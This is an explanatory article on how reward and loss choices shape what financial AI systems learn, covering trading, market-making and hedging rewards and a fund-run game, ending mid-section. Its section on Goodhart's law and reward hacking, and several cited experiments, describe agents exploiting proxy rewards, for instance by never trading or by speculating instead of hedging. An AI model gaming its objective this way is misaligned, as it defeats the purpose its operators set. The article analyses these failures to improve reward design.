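# How the objective given to a financial AI system shapes what it learns

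## What does it mean to give a financial AI system an objective?

A financial AI system is a computer program that has learned from data to predict, recommend or act in some part of finance. Banks use such systems to estimate which borrowers will default and to flag payments that look like money laundering. Trading firms use them to quote prices and place orders, and central banks and other supervisors use them to look for banks in trouble. People choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it scores well on that measure, without anyone specifying in advance what it should do in every case. The formula for the measure is called the objective function.

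An objective function is narrower than a purpose. The purpose is what the people responsible want, such as fair markets, fewer bank failures or a decent pension for a client, even if they can't measure it. Training requires a number to optimise, so developers usually choose a measurable proxy for the purpose. Whether the system serves the purpose then depends largely on how closely the proxy still tracks it under powerful optimisation.

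### From purpose to policy

A market maker is a firm that continually posts two prices for a share, a bid at which it will buy and a slightly higher ask at which it will sell. It makes its money from the gap between them, called the spread. Suppose its managers' purpose is to earn a steady income from the spread without large gambles on where the price goes next. A developer turns that purpose into an objective function, such as the day's trading profit, and picks training data, such as a year of recorded orders. The training procedure tries out behaviour on those data and keeps what increases the profit. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. For example, the policy might lower both prices when the firm holds 500 shares and the market is falling.

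Every step in this chain can go wrong. The formula may leave something out. A day's profit is the same number whether it came from a thousand small spreads or one lucky bet, so maximising average profit does not discourage a system from betting. Even if the formula is sound, the data may lack important events. A policy trained only on a calm year, for example, has not learned how to handle a crash. This is a severe problem for supervisors. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in only one year out of 43, so twenty years of one country's records may well contain none. Training itself can also fail, either by stopping short of the best policy or by fitting quirks of past data that do not recur.

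An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour often cannot tell whether a bad objective or too little training caused it. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, demonstrates this with a simulated agent in a small world with pits it should avoid, changing only the reward for ending up in a pit. At +20, the nearest pit was the best destination under the rule as written, and the agent learned to seek it in all ten training runs. At +5, the agent also headed for the pit, but only because it had not trained enough. Staying out was still the better choice under the written rule, and would have been until the reward rose above about 7.8. This case was first mistaken for a fault in the reward. An under-trained agent needs only more training, but more training on a bad objective makes the problem worse, so the objective has to be rewritten.

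### Labels, rewards and instructions

In a predictive model, the objective is defined by labels and a loss. A label is the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict, such as 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. The loss is a formula that measures how wrong a prediction was. Under the logarithmic loss, a common choice, a model that gave a 90% chance of default to a borrower who did default incurs a loss of about 0.1. If it had given a 10% chance, the loss would be about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss.

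A model trained on labelled examples learns to match the labels, whatever they record. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) name fraud detectors among the systems that learn this way. If investigators missed a fraudulent payment, the training data label it as honest, and a model that correctly flags it during training gets a worse score.

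Trading is harder to treat this way, since nobody can label the correct order to place at 10:31 on a Tuesday. Here developers often turn to reinforcement learning. The system, or agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. It learns a policy that makes the expected long-run total as large as possible:

E [ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives two examples: a trading program whose reward is realised profit, and a central bank that learns an interest-rate rule by maximising a measure of welfare in a simulated economy. The mathematics is the same for both, and only the reward makes one a speculator and the other a public servant.

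Q-learning is one of the oldest and simplest methods of this kind. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a: its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new situation is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. The bracketed term is the target (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old estimate, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. If the old estimate is 5, the reward 1, the best next entry 10, γ 0.9 and α 0.1, the target is 10 and the entry rises to 5.5. The agent usually picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries another at random. Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*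 that the table converges on the best possible values if the situations are finite in number, the agent explores enough and the step sizes are suitable. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network and lose that guarantee. In either case, people's wishes influence the agent only through the reward r, so a consideration that affects neither the current reward nor later ones does not affect what the agent learns.

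A language model can be given its objective in words, such as "grow this portfolio, but avoid large losses." The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) distinguishes this from training. A prompt, including any examples and retrieved records, conditions the model's decisions, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations changes its parameters and reinforcement learning shapes a policy through reward. A written instruction can express goals that no one has a formula for, such as "treat clients fairly". But the model must then interpret what "large" means and how to balance growth against losses, based on earlier training that had its own objectives. Developers can combine these methods, so a trading agent may have been trained on a reward that conflicts with its user's instruction.

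### Objectives, constraints and metrics

An objective is a quantity that the system is meant to increase. A constraint is a condition that the system must meet even if doing so lowers its score, such as a ban on holding more than 10,000 shares. Developers often put a limit into the objective as a penalty instead, but a large enough profit can outweigh a penalty. A metric is the number people use to judge the system afterwards, and it may differ from the one the system learned to raise.

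Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, ran a small experiment in which all of these appear. They simulated a single stock whose price moved at random and trained two market-making agents over 400 episodes of at most 200 steps. For one agent the loss was simply minus the profit, −p. For the other it was

−p + max(0, c_min − c) + max(0, (i − i_max) · S)

where c is cash, i the number of shares held and S the share price. The added terms are penalties: they grow as cash falls below a floor or holdings rise above a cap, and the agent may incur them if the profit is worth it. A harder limit applied to both agents, since an episode ended at once if cash ran out or holdings fell below zero. Nand and Guney then judged both by profit alone.

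The agent trained with penalties made more profit than the agent trained on profit alone. The profit-only agent went through long stretches with a reward of exactly zero, and Nand and Guney suspect that it had set its two prices so far apart that hardly anyone would trade. They tested only one invented stock with constant volatility, so the result is weak evidence about real markets. Still, it suggests that training on a metric alone is not always the best way to score well on it.

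The opposite mistake is to trust a high training score. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Quantum Reinforcement Learning Trading Agent for Sector Rotation*, trained five models to move money between 47 sectors of the Taiwanese stock market, using data from 2007 to 2019, and tested them on data from 2020 to mid-2025. A model earned a reward of 1 when the sector it chose was among the ten largest at the next step. The model with the highest final training reward, 2,883, had the lowest test return, 93%. Another, with a reward of 2,737, returned 125% and had a higher Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns), at 0.88 against 0.71. This reward could mislead because a sector can stay among the ten largest while its shares lose money. However, the model with the lowest reward also did badly, and the five models differed in design, so the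 reward doesn't fully explain the results.

### Who sets the objective

In a bank, several groups help shape a model's objective. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US regulators issued together in April 2026, describes development as starting with a clear statement of purpose. The developer's judgement then shapes the design, data and assumptions. The model's users contribute business knowledge, and experts with enough independence and standing to force changes examine the result, which the regulators call "effective challenge". Later, the bank compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes. Senior managers may therefore be responsible for the purpose while a developer several levels below them chooses the label and the loss function. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that directs a language model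 through written instructions must decide for itself which controls to apply.

Trading firms publish much less about how they do this. Researchers mostly assume that a practitioner will translate the investor's wishes into numbers. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, for example, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) propose a reward with four components of return and risk, each with a weight that practitioners can set to match an investor's preferences. The proposal isn't evidence of what firms do, but a firm that used it would need someone to express the investor's fear of loss as a weight.

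A supervisory authority gets its purpose from legislation and politics. Its microprudential aims concern the soundness and conduct of individual firms, and its macroprudential aims concern the stability of the whole financial system. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI is far better suited to microprudential work, because data are plentiful and the rules seldom change in the time it takes to make a decision. Macroprudential aims are hard to state except in very general terms, and they shift with lobbying and changes of government. An official who wrote such an aim as a formula would be making public policy.

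### Predefined and learned criteria

The examples so far use a predefined criterion, meaning that someone wrote down what counts as success, such as profit or default within a year, before training began. A system can instead use a learned criterion, which it infers from people's choices, ratings or past decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction between proxy rewards that a designer writes by hand and those that come from human feedback, which may be noisy or inconsistent. A financial supervisor's system could use both. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, AI can keep up with the aims of microprudential regulation by taking in changes to the rulebook and observing how human supervisors act.

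The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as one that works out "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase. The European Commission interprets explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward. It interprets implicit objectives as unstated goals that can be deduced from the system's behaviour or assumptions, and these may arise from the training data. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, but under it a system can meet the definition even if the firm never wrote down an objective.

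The two pairs of terms do not match perfectly. A fraud detector has an explicit loss function that any auditor can read, but its working definition of fraud comes from thousands of labels that investigators assigned one at a time. The source of the label matters. "Borrower missed three payments" records an event under a rule fixed beforehand, whereas "analyst filed a report" records a human judgement, and a model that reproduces that judgement learns the analyst's criterion, including its mistakes.

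The AI Act also distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", the use for which the provider intends it. The two can differ, so the purpose a provider declares does not show what formula the system uses as its objective.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists knew about the problem with proxies long before machine learning. In 1974 Charles Goodhart formulated what is now called Goodhart's law, that a regularity observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Suppose that banks with plenty of cash have rarely failed, and a supervisor starts to rank banks by the cash they report at the end of each quarter. Weak banks can then borrow cash for that one day, which raises the figure without making them safer. Reported cash no longer predicts survival as it did before, because the ranking gives banks a reason to inflate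 it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, and the system doing the optimising can do this alone. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, and they trace many of them to a gap between what designers intended and the reward they wrote. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might push things under the table. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* formally defines hacking as occurring where, for some situation and action, the proxy reward is far above the true one. This definition is a little too broad, since an overvalued action does no harm if the agent never takes it. The paper's measure of damage accounts for this by averaging the gap between the two rewards over the situations and actions that the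 agent's policy leads to.

For example, a trading agent might receive a penalty equal to its losses and no reward for gains. The highest total reward it can reach is zero, which it can guarantee by never trading. An agent that learns never to trade has therefore correctly solved the problem it was given.

Something similar happened in *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which trained market-making agents on a year of order data for Amazon's shares. The rewards counted gains, but none of the learned strategies made a net profit, and the agents came to trade very rarely. Mohl and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rewards, which did not account for the volume traded, so the best policy seemed to be to avoid losses by never trading. The agent did much worse with an alternative set of actions that required it to post orders at every step.

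Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whose purpose we consider. If a firm cannot trade at a profit, its owner is right to stay out of the market. But an exchange wants market makers so that others can always find a price, and an agent that hardly ever trades is close to useless for that. Mohl and colleagues' metric did not reveal this problem, because they judged their agents by portfolio value, and by that measure the agent that hardly traded beat the standard textbook strategy.

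## How does the choice of reward change what a trading system learns?

Suppose a trading system could learn any of three strategies, and cash earns nothing. Strategy A returns 12% a year on average, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 30%. Strategy B returns 6% on average, with a volatility of 8%. Strategy C earns 5% in 98% of years and loses 40% in the other 2%, for an average of 4.1% and a volatility of 6.3%. Reinforcement learning moves a system towards whichever strategy earns the most reward, and which one that is depends on which of the commonly used rewards the developer chooses.

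### Profit

The simplest reward is the change in wealth at each step, Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁. These changes add up to the total profit over a trading period. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Moody and Saffell, 1998), an early paper on the subject, calls profit the natural measure for a trader who doesn't care about risk. By this measure, A is the better choice.

Rewarding profit also encourages large positions. If a trade has a positive expected profit, doubling it doubles the expected reward, so the agent learns to trade up to whatever limit the market or the developer imposes. The reward is the same whether the money came from good forecasts or from tacit collusion with rivals. If the developer leaves out trading costs, the agent learns to trade as though trading were free. Readers often can't check whether costs were left out, because transaction costs were stated for only 47 of the 80 language-model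 trading systems that *Agentic Trading* examined most closely.

A common variant is the logarithmic return, ln(Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁). *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (Liu and Yang, 2025) uses it as one of its rewards. Logarithmic returns add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth, so they handle compounding correctly. They also discourage risk somewhat, because a loss lowers the reward more than a gain of the same size raises it. The reward is 0.41 for gaining half of one's wealth, −0.69 for losing half, and negative infinity for losing everything.

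### Variance and the Sharpe ratio

Developers can make caution explicit by subtracting a penalty for variance, the square of volatility:

score = average return − (λ/2) × variance

The number λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. At λ = 1, A still has the highest score, with 7.5% against 5.7% for B. At λ = 3, A's score drops to −1.5% and B has the highest, with 5.0%. Above about λ = 15.6, C has the highest score because its variance is smaller than B's (0.0040 against 0.0064). The most risk-averse investors therefore end up with C, which has a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing 40%.

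The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by the volatility instead. B ranks first with 0.75, followed by C with about 0.65 and A with 0.40. The ratio does not depend on the size of the bet. An investor who borrows at the zero interest rate to double B gets a 12% return with 16% volatility, which has the same Sharpe ratio as B and beats A outright. An agent can therefore use the ratio to choose which portfolio to hold, but the developer has to decide separately how much money to put into it.

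A Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, whereas an agent needs a reward after each step. Moody and Saffell's solution was the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how far the latest return moves a running estimate of the ratio. The program keeps a moving average m of returns and another, q, of squared returns:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + η (Rₜ − mₜ₋₁)

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ + η (Rₜ² − qₜ₋₁)

Here Rₜ is the latest return and η sets how quickly old returns fade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses 1/252, since a year has about 252 trading days. The reward, with m and q at their previous values, is

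Dₜ = [ q (Rₜ − m) − ½ m (Rₜ² − q) ] / (q − m²)^{3/2}

Suppose an agent has averaged a return of 0.5% per step with a volatility of 1%, so that in percentage units m is 0.5 and q is 1.25. A return of 1% then gives a reward of 0.69, and a loss of 1% gives −1.81. The reward peaks at R = q/m, which here is a gain of 2.5% with a reward of 1.25. A gain of 5% gives −0.31, the same as no gain, because the rise in estimated volatility outweighs the rise in the average return. An agent that learns from this reward therefore has reason to avoid occasional very large profits, which few investors would want it to do.

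### Downside risk and losses missing from the data

Downside measures count only losses as risk. The downside deviation is the square root of the average of min(R, 0)² for each return R, so positive returns count as zero. Dividing the average return by the downside deviation gives a downside version of the Sharpe ratio, often called the Sortino ratio. Liu and Yang also derive a step-by-step form of this ratio. In their formula, the reward rises linearly with the size of a gain, with no peak beyond which larger gains reduce it.

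The table compares the three strategies on four scores. The downside scores for A and B are calculated assuming that their returns follow a bell curve.

| Score | A | B | C | C, if the data contain no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 12% | 6% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Return minus variance penalty, λ = 3 | −1.50% | 5.04% | 3.50% | 5.00% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 | no upper limit |
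| Average return over downside deviation | 0.80 | 2.1 | 0.72 | no upper limit |

With correct probabilities, the downside ratio ranks C last, as most people probably would. But a ten-year record has about an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) of containing no crash. In such a record, C earns 5% every year, so its volatility and downside deviation are both zero and it looks riskless. Programmers usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.0001, C scores 500, far above any other strategy.

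A record with a crash isn't much more accurate. There is a 17% chance that exactly one of the ten years is a crash year, in which case C's Sharpe ratio is about 0.04. No ten-year record gives a ratio close to the true 0.65. Changing the formula doesn't solve this, because every formula in the table uses the same ten numbers.

Strategies like C are common. A trader who sells a straddle, meaning an option to buy and an option to sell the same asset at the same price, collects a steady income while prices are calm but can lose far more when they move sharply. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) trained agents to decide when to close such positions on the S&P 500 share index. One term of the reward penalised expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases, which firms also use to set risk limits. Such a penalty can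 only act on the extreme losses in the training data, and removing it changed little. The average return over five runs rose from 35.6% to 36.8%, and the largest drawdown, or fall from a previous peak, rose from 4.00% to 4.16%.

### Rewards with several parts

Since each measure misses something, many researchers combine them. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) starts from the differential Sharpe ratio and subtracts a multiple of the squared increase in drawdown. The penalty applies only in steps where the drawdown deepens, so the agent isn't penalized again while it recovers.

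The four-part reward of Srivastava and colleagues is, with a zero risk-free rate,

w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × (return − benchmark return) / β + w₄ × annual return / β

where β, or beta, measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The last two terms favour portfolios that do well without simply following the market up. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the reward stays within bounds because β normally lies between about 0.3 and 3. That is reasonable for individual shares, but their agent can also sell short, and by offsetting one position with another it could bring the β of the whole portfolio close to zero. A portfolio that returned 2% with a β of 0.02 would score 1.0 on the last term before weighting, and one that returned 12% with a β of 1 would score 0.12. Adding terms gives an agent more ways to earn reward, including some that nobody intended.

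Adding terms to a reward can also make the result hard to predict. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a currency-trading reward with eleven weighted terms. Profit after costs has a weight of 1.00 and a forced closure of the account has a weight of 2.00, while most of the others, such as penalties for volatility and overtrading, have weights of 0.12 or less. Saidd began with profit and added the other terms in stages, training an agent on euro-dollar prices at each stage. The Sharpe ratios, in order, were 0.41, 0.24, 0.64, 0.69, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.77.

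One of the terms penalises adding to a losing position, which can easily turn a small loss into a large one. The agent trained on the full reward did this more than the agent trained at the first stage, with an average depth of 0.169 against 0.121, the opposite of what a developer would have predicted from the list of penalties alone. Saidd ran each version only once and measured performance on the training data, so chance could explain any of these differences.

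### Experiments that change only the reward

*The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* (Bertašius, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, compares five families of reward for trading the euro-dollar exchange rate, holding everything else fixed to isolate the reward's effect. The data ran from January 2022 to May 2025 in 15-minute steps, with 70% for training and 30% for evaluation. Every agent used the same small neural network and the same version of Q-learning, and Bertašius trained each for 50 passes through the data with five random seeds (starting points for the random numbers that training uses). The table gives average results for the version of each family that the thesis analyses in detail, on starting capital of about 10,000.

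| Reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 9.3% | 1.14 | 765 | 186 |
| Sortino ratio of the last 100 returns | 2.2% | 0.30 | 1,001 | 273 |
| Weighted mix of profit, risk, costs and drawdown | 6.6% | 0.96 | 396 | 959 |
| Score from a second network trained on returns | 6.3% | 0.77 | 862 | 353 |
| Profit minus that of an expert with hindsight | −3.1% | −0.34 | 1,151 | 53 |

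The agent trained on plain profit had a better Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown than the one trained on a risk-adjusted reward. The thesis concludes that risk-adjusted rewards lowered drawdowns, but its figures show the reverse. The design of the risk-adjusted reward probably explains part of the agent's worse performance. At each step, the reward was the ratio for the last 100 returns, and the agent's latest action had influenced only one of them. A good trade could therefore raise the reward for the next 99 steps regardless of what the agent did in them. The agent also didn't observe those past returns, so much of the reward was noise to it. The weighted mix, which penalized drawdown directly, cut the largest drawdown by almost half.

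All these returns are probably too high. Bertašius saved a copy of each agent after every pass, tested the copies on the evaluation data and analysed the best one, so the same data was used to select the agents and to evaluate them. The thesis is also inconsistent about transaction costs, describing a fee on every trade in one place and stating in another that such costs are excluded. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that made 959 trades.

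Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) got a more expected result. They trained agents only on data from the FTSE, a British share index, varying only the reward, and then tested them on several other share indices. Profit-based rewards led to aggressive trading and more variable results. Risk-aware rewards, and sparse ones that give feedback only occasionally, led to steadier behaviour and smaller drawdowns. The two studies are compatible if "risk-adjusted" covers formulas that lead agents to learn very different things.

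An experiment with cryptocurrencies supports that reading. *AllocFlow* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides money among 20 perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that allow bets on rising or falling prices. The system first learned to imitate an existing strategy. Reinforcement learning then improved it by comparing eight candidate portfolios at a time on their results over the next 24 hours. All eight were scaled to the same total size so that none could score higher just by being larger. The researchers repeated this second stage with four different rewards and tested the results, after fees, on data from November 2024 to December 2025.

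| Reward in the second stage | Annual return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 27.8% | 29.1% | 0.95 |
| Sharpe ratio | 51.4% | 12.8% | 2.19 |
| Cumulative return | 60.6% | 16.8% | 2.15 |
| Average return | 58.4% | 17.2% | 2.05 |
| "Risk-adjusted return" | −10.6% | 28.6% | −0.48 |

The first three rewards did roughly what their names suggest. Training on return earned the most, and training on the Sharpe ratio gave the smallest drawdown. The differences in return and drawdown exceed the variation between the five seeds that Wang and colleagues ran with the Sharpe reward, but the small advantage in Sharpe ratio does not. The reward called "risk-adjusted return" turned a profitable strategy into a losing one.

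Wang and colleagues also tried to make the reward more realistic by including trading fees. The system traded less, but its largest drawdown doubled to 26.0% and its Sharpe ratio after fees fell to 1.37. These results come from a single run. A possible reason is that the reward compared the fees with the profits from holding each portfolio for 24 hours, although the system could change its portfolio every hour.

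Liu and Yang's comparison counts most against the idea that rewarding the Sharpe ratio produces a good one. They used two learning algorithms to train agents to weight the 200 largest US shares each month, and tested the agents on the years 2000 to 2020. With the better algorithm, the agent trained on log returns achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.94, the one trained on the downside ratio 0.85, and the one trained on the differential Sharpe ratio only 0.41. The differential Sharpe ratio also came last with the other algorithm, at 0.03, against 0.42 for log returns and 0.62 for the downside ratio. Liu and Yang write that log returns always gave the best agent, but the downside ratio did better with the second algorithm.

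One suggested reason that log returns work well is that the agent's inputs are themselves a kind of return, so the link from input to reward is simple. Scarce data may also matter. Ten years of monthly training data contain only 120 observations, which give a rough estimate of volatility, so an agent can learn more from a crude reward that is measured well than from a better one that is mostly noise.

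One way to reduce this difficulty is to add the Sharpe ratio to an objective that already gives a clear signal. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) added a Sharpe term to the loss of a model that predicts share returns. Over ten seeds, this improved risk-adjusted performance and often the return.

The reward can also matter very little. The study of straddles tried four versions of the reward, including one with no extra terms, and the average Sharpe ratios were all between 1.63 and 1.68. Its agents started from a network already trained on labelled examples, and they decided only when to close a position. An agent with a good starting policy and few choices has little room to respond to a different reward.

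### Rewards for market makers

A market maker earns money in two ways, and its owner usually wants only one of them. If mₜ is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask in the market, the profit in one step is

profit = spread income + inventory × (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)

The second part is the gain or loss on the firm's inventory, the shares it already holds. An agent rewarded for profit can raise its score by building up inventory when it expects the price to rise, which is speculation.

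Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018) tested two corrections to the reward in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*. Symmetric dampening removes a fraction η of every inventory gain or loss from the reward. Asymmetric dampening removes the same fraction of gains but leaves losses whole. Suppose η is 0.6 and an agent holding 500 shares earns €5 from the spread while the price moves by 10 cents. If the price rises, the reward is €25 under either method. If it falls, the reward is −€15 with symmetric dampening and −€45 with asymmetric dampening.

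| Reward | Price rises 10 cents | Price falls 10 cents | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 55 | −45 | 5 |
| Symmetrically dampened | 25 | −15 | 5 |
| Asymmetrically dampened | 25 | −45 | −10 |

Under either of the first two rewards, holding shares is worthwhile when the chance of a rise exceeds 50%. Symmetric dampening only makes speculation less important relative to the spread. Under the asymmetric reward, the agent keeps 40% of its gains and all of its losses, so holding shares is worthwhile only when the chance of a rise exceeds about 71%. In effect, this reward penalizes holding inventory, and more heavily when prices are volatile.

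Spooner and colleagues trained their agents in a simulator that reconstructed the order books of ten shares from eight months of 2010 data. Using plain profit as the reward regularly made learning unstable, while asymmetric dampening produced higher and more consistent returns.

Later work supports the idea but finds this version too weak. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several rewards over 150 trading sessions. The asymmetrically dampened reward came second on profit, behind a new reward with an explicit inventory term, and plain profit did much worse. But agents trained on either the dampened reward or plain profit controlled their inventory poorly. The arithmetic above suggests this is because an agent that is confident enough of a price rise still gains by holding a large position. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order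 Books* (2023) therefore combines dampened profit with a separate reward for trading at good prices and a direct penalty on the amount of inventory.

How much a direct penalty lowers the average result depends on the market. In one simulated setting in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty cut the standard deviation of the results from 8.20 to 2.81 and the average from 7.95 to 6.03. Most firms would probably accept that trade-off. With a larger inventory capacity, the same penalty had less effect, reducing the standard deviation from 2.39 to 1.41 and the average from 5.35 to 4.66. The study also suggests that a fixed penalty controls inventory badly when order flow depends on market conditions, and that the penalty should then vary with them.

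Too large a penalty stops the agent from trading. *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019) tested three penalties on inventory risk. Their sizes had to be set by trial and error, because with a very large penalty the agent quoted buying and selling prices so far apart that nobody would trade with it. Wang and colleagues prove a simple version of this result: holding nothing is an optimal policy if no asset's expected return exceeds the cost of trading it and any risk penalty is zero when the agent holds nothing.

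A moderate penalty in the reward can lead a trading agent to offer customers better prices, even when the reward doesn't measure how customers fare. In the simulation by Nand and Guney, the agent trained with penalties generally set its buying and selling prices closer together than the profit-only agent did. A developer couldn't count on the same result in another market.

### When a hedging system learns to speculate

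A bank that sells a call option must pay the buyer if the share price ends above an agreed level. The bank buys some of the shares so that their gains offset the payout if the price rises. In 2018 Hans Buehler and colleagues proposed "deep hedging", in which a neural network learns how many shares to hold by training on thousands of simulated price paths. Its objective is a risk-adjusted score of the bank's profit or loss after the payout and trading costs. The bank's purpose is to reduce risk, but the score also increases with average profit. If the simulated share price tends to rise, the network can improve its score by holding more shares than the hedge requires.

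The effect is easy to calculate for a single period without trading costs, using the variance penalty from earlier. Let L be the bank's loss on the option, X the change in the share price, and μ and σ² the average and variance of X. The number of shares that maximises the score is

a = Cov(L, X) / σ² + μ / (λσ²)

The first term is the hedge, and the second is a bet on the trend, or drift. The bet would be the best position even if the bank had sold no option. Suppose the bank's loss grows by €50 for every €1 rise in the share price. The price change has a mean of €0.10 and a standard deviation of €2, and λ is 0.001. The formula then gives 50 shares for the hedge and 25 for the bet. A network that learns to hold 75 shares has optimised its objective correctly, but the extra 25 shares leave the bank exposed to a fall in the price.

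The bet would be unwise even for a bank that wanted to speculate, because the simulated trend is usually little better than a guess. The network learns to trade as if the trend were exact. But for a share with 20% annual volatility, ten years of data give an average annual return with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is as large as the return many investors hope for.

A developer can fix this by removing the trend from the simulated prices before training. For a single stock, this can be done by shifting the price changes so that they average zero. The second term of the formula then disappears, and the network learns to hold 50 shares.

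This is harder when the network can also trade options, because a simulation may make it look profitable to buy or sell them in many combinations. In 2021, Buehler and colleagues proposed a more general method, which changes how much each simulated path counts. They first train a network that has nothing to hedge, so any profit it finds must come from speculation. They then give less weight to the paths on which it made money and more to those on which it lost, until no strategy is profitable on average. Finally, they train the hedging network on the reweighted paths.

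For example, suppose a price has a 55% chance of rising by €1 and a 45% chance of falling by €1. Under exponential utility, a standard measure of risk-adjusted value, the best speculative position gives the rise a weight of about 0.905 and the fall a weight of about 1.106. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives about 0.498 in both cases, so after rescaling the two outcomes are equally likely and the upward trend disappears. With trading costs, some trend can remain, as long as it is too small for any trade to cover its costs.

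This correction changes only the data, not the objective function. However, reweighting cannot add events that the simulation left out. If none of the simulated paths contains a crash, the probability of a crash is zero under any set of weights, and the network will not learn to hedge against one.

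## Is a correct objective enough?

A system can miss the best strategy even when its reward is right, because training has to find that strategy from a limited number of trials, and in finance the results of those trials depend heavily on luck. For the same reason, systems with the same objective can learn to behave quite differently. Developers who compare rewards usually assume instead that a system will learn whichever strategy its reward ranks highest.

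### A run on a fund

Investors can take money out of a mutual fund at short notice, but the fund may need time to sell its assets at a good price. If many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell cheaply, and those who stay bear the cost. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, turns this problem into a game for 50 investors. Twenty always stay. The other 30 are AI systems, and each decides whether to redeem its share or stay.

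An investor who redeems receives 1. An investor who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments, which economists call its fundamentals. The figure of 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry, since the fund must give up assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash.

Suppose θ is 0.7. If everyone stays, each investor receives 1.4. If the other 29 AI investors redeem, the one that stays receives only 0.92 and would have done better to redeem too. So "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both equilibria: no investor can gain by changing only its own choice. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and when θ is above about 0.77, staying is best whatever they do. Whenever θ is above 0.5, redeeming makes the investors worse off as a group.

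Anand and colleagues gave this game to two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used Q-learning and did not know the formula. They learned only from their payoffs over 500,000 rounds, choosing at random less often as training went on. The second kind were copies of DeepSeek's language model R1. Each copy received the formula and the value of θ in a prompt that included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your return". These copies made their decisions without practice. Both kinds had the same objective, to maximize their own payoff.

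The Q-learners and the language models both behaved as theory predicts in the easy cases, all redeeming when θ was below 0.5 and all staying when it was above 0.77. Between those values, the Q-learners switched together from redeeming to staying at a θ of about 0.56, which is the right cutoff for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay. Some of the language models redeemed while others stayed at the same θ.

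Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff from staying unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average should not change its behaviour, and the language models hardly changed theirs. But the Q-learners now redeemed at almost every value of θ, including values at which staying was best whatever other investors did.

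### The hot stove effect

The Q-learners' mistake came from how they updated their estimates. After each round, an investor's new estimate for the action it had taken was 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8 and all the other investors stay. Staying then pays 2 in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce a correct estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the 1 an investor can get by redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but it is bound to happen in a training run of this length.

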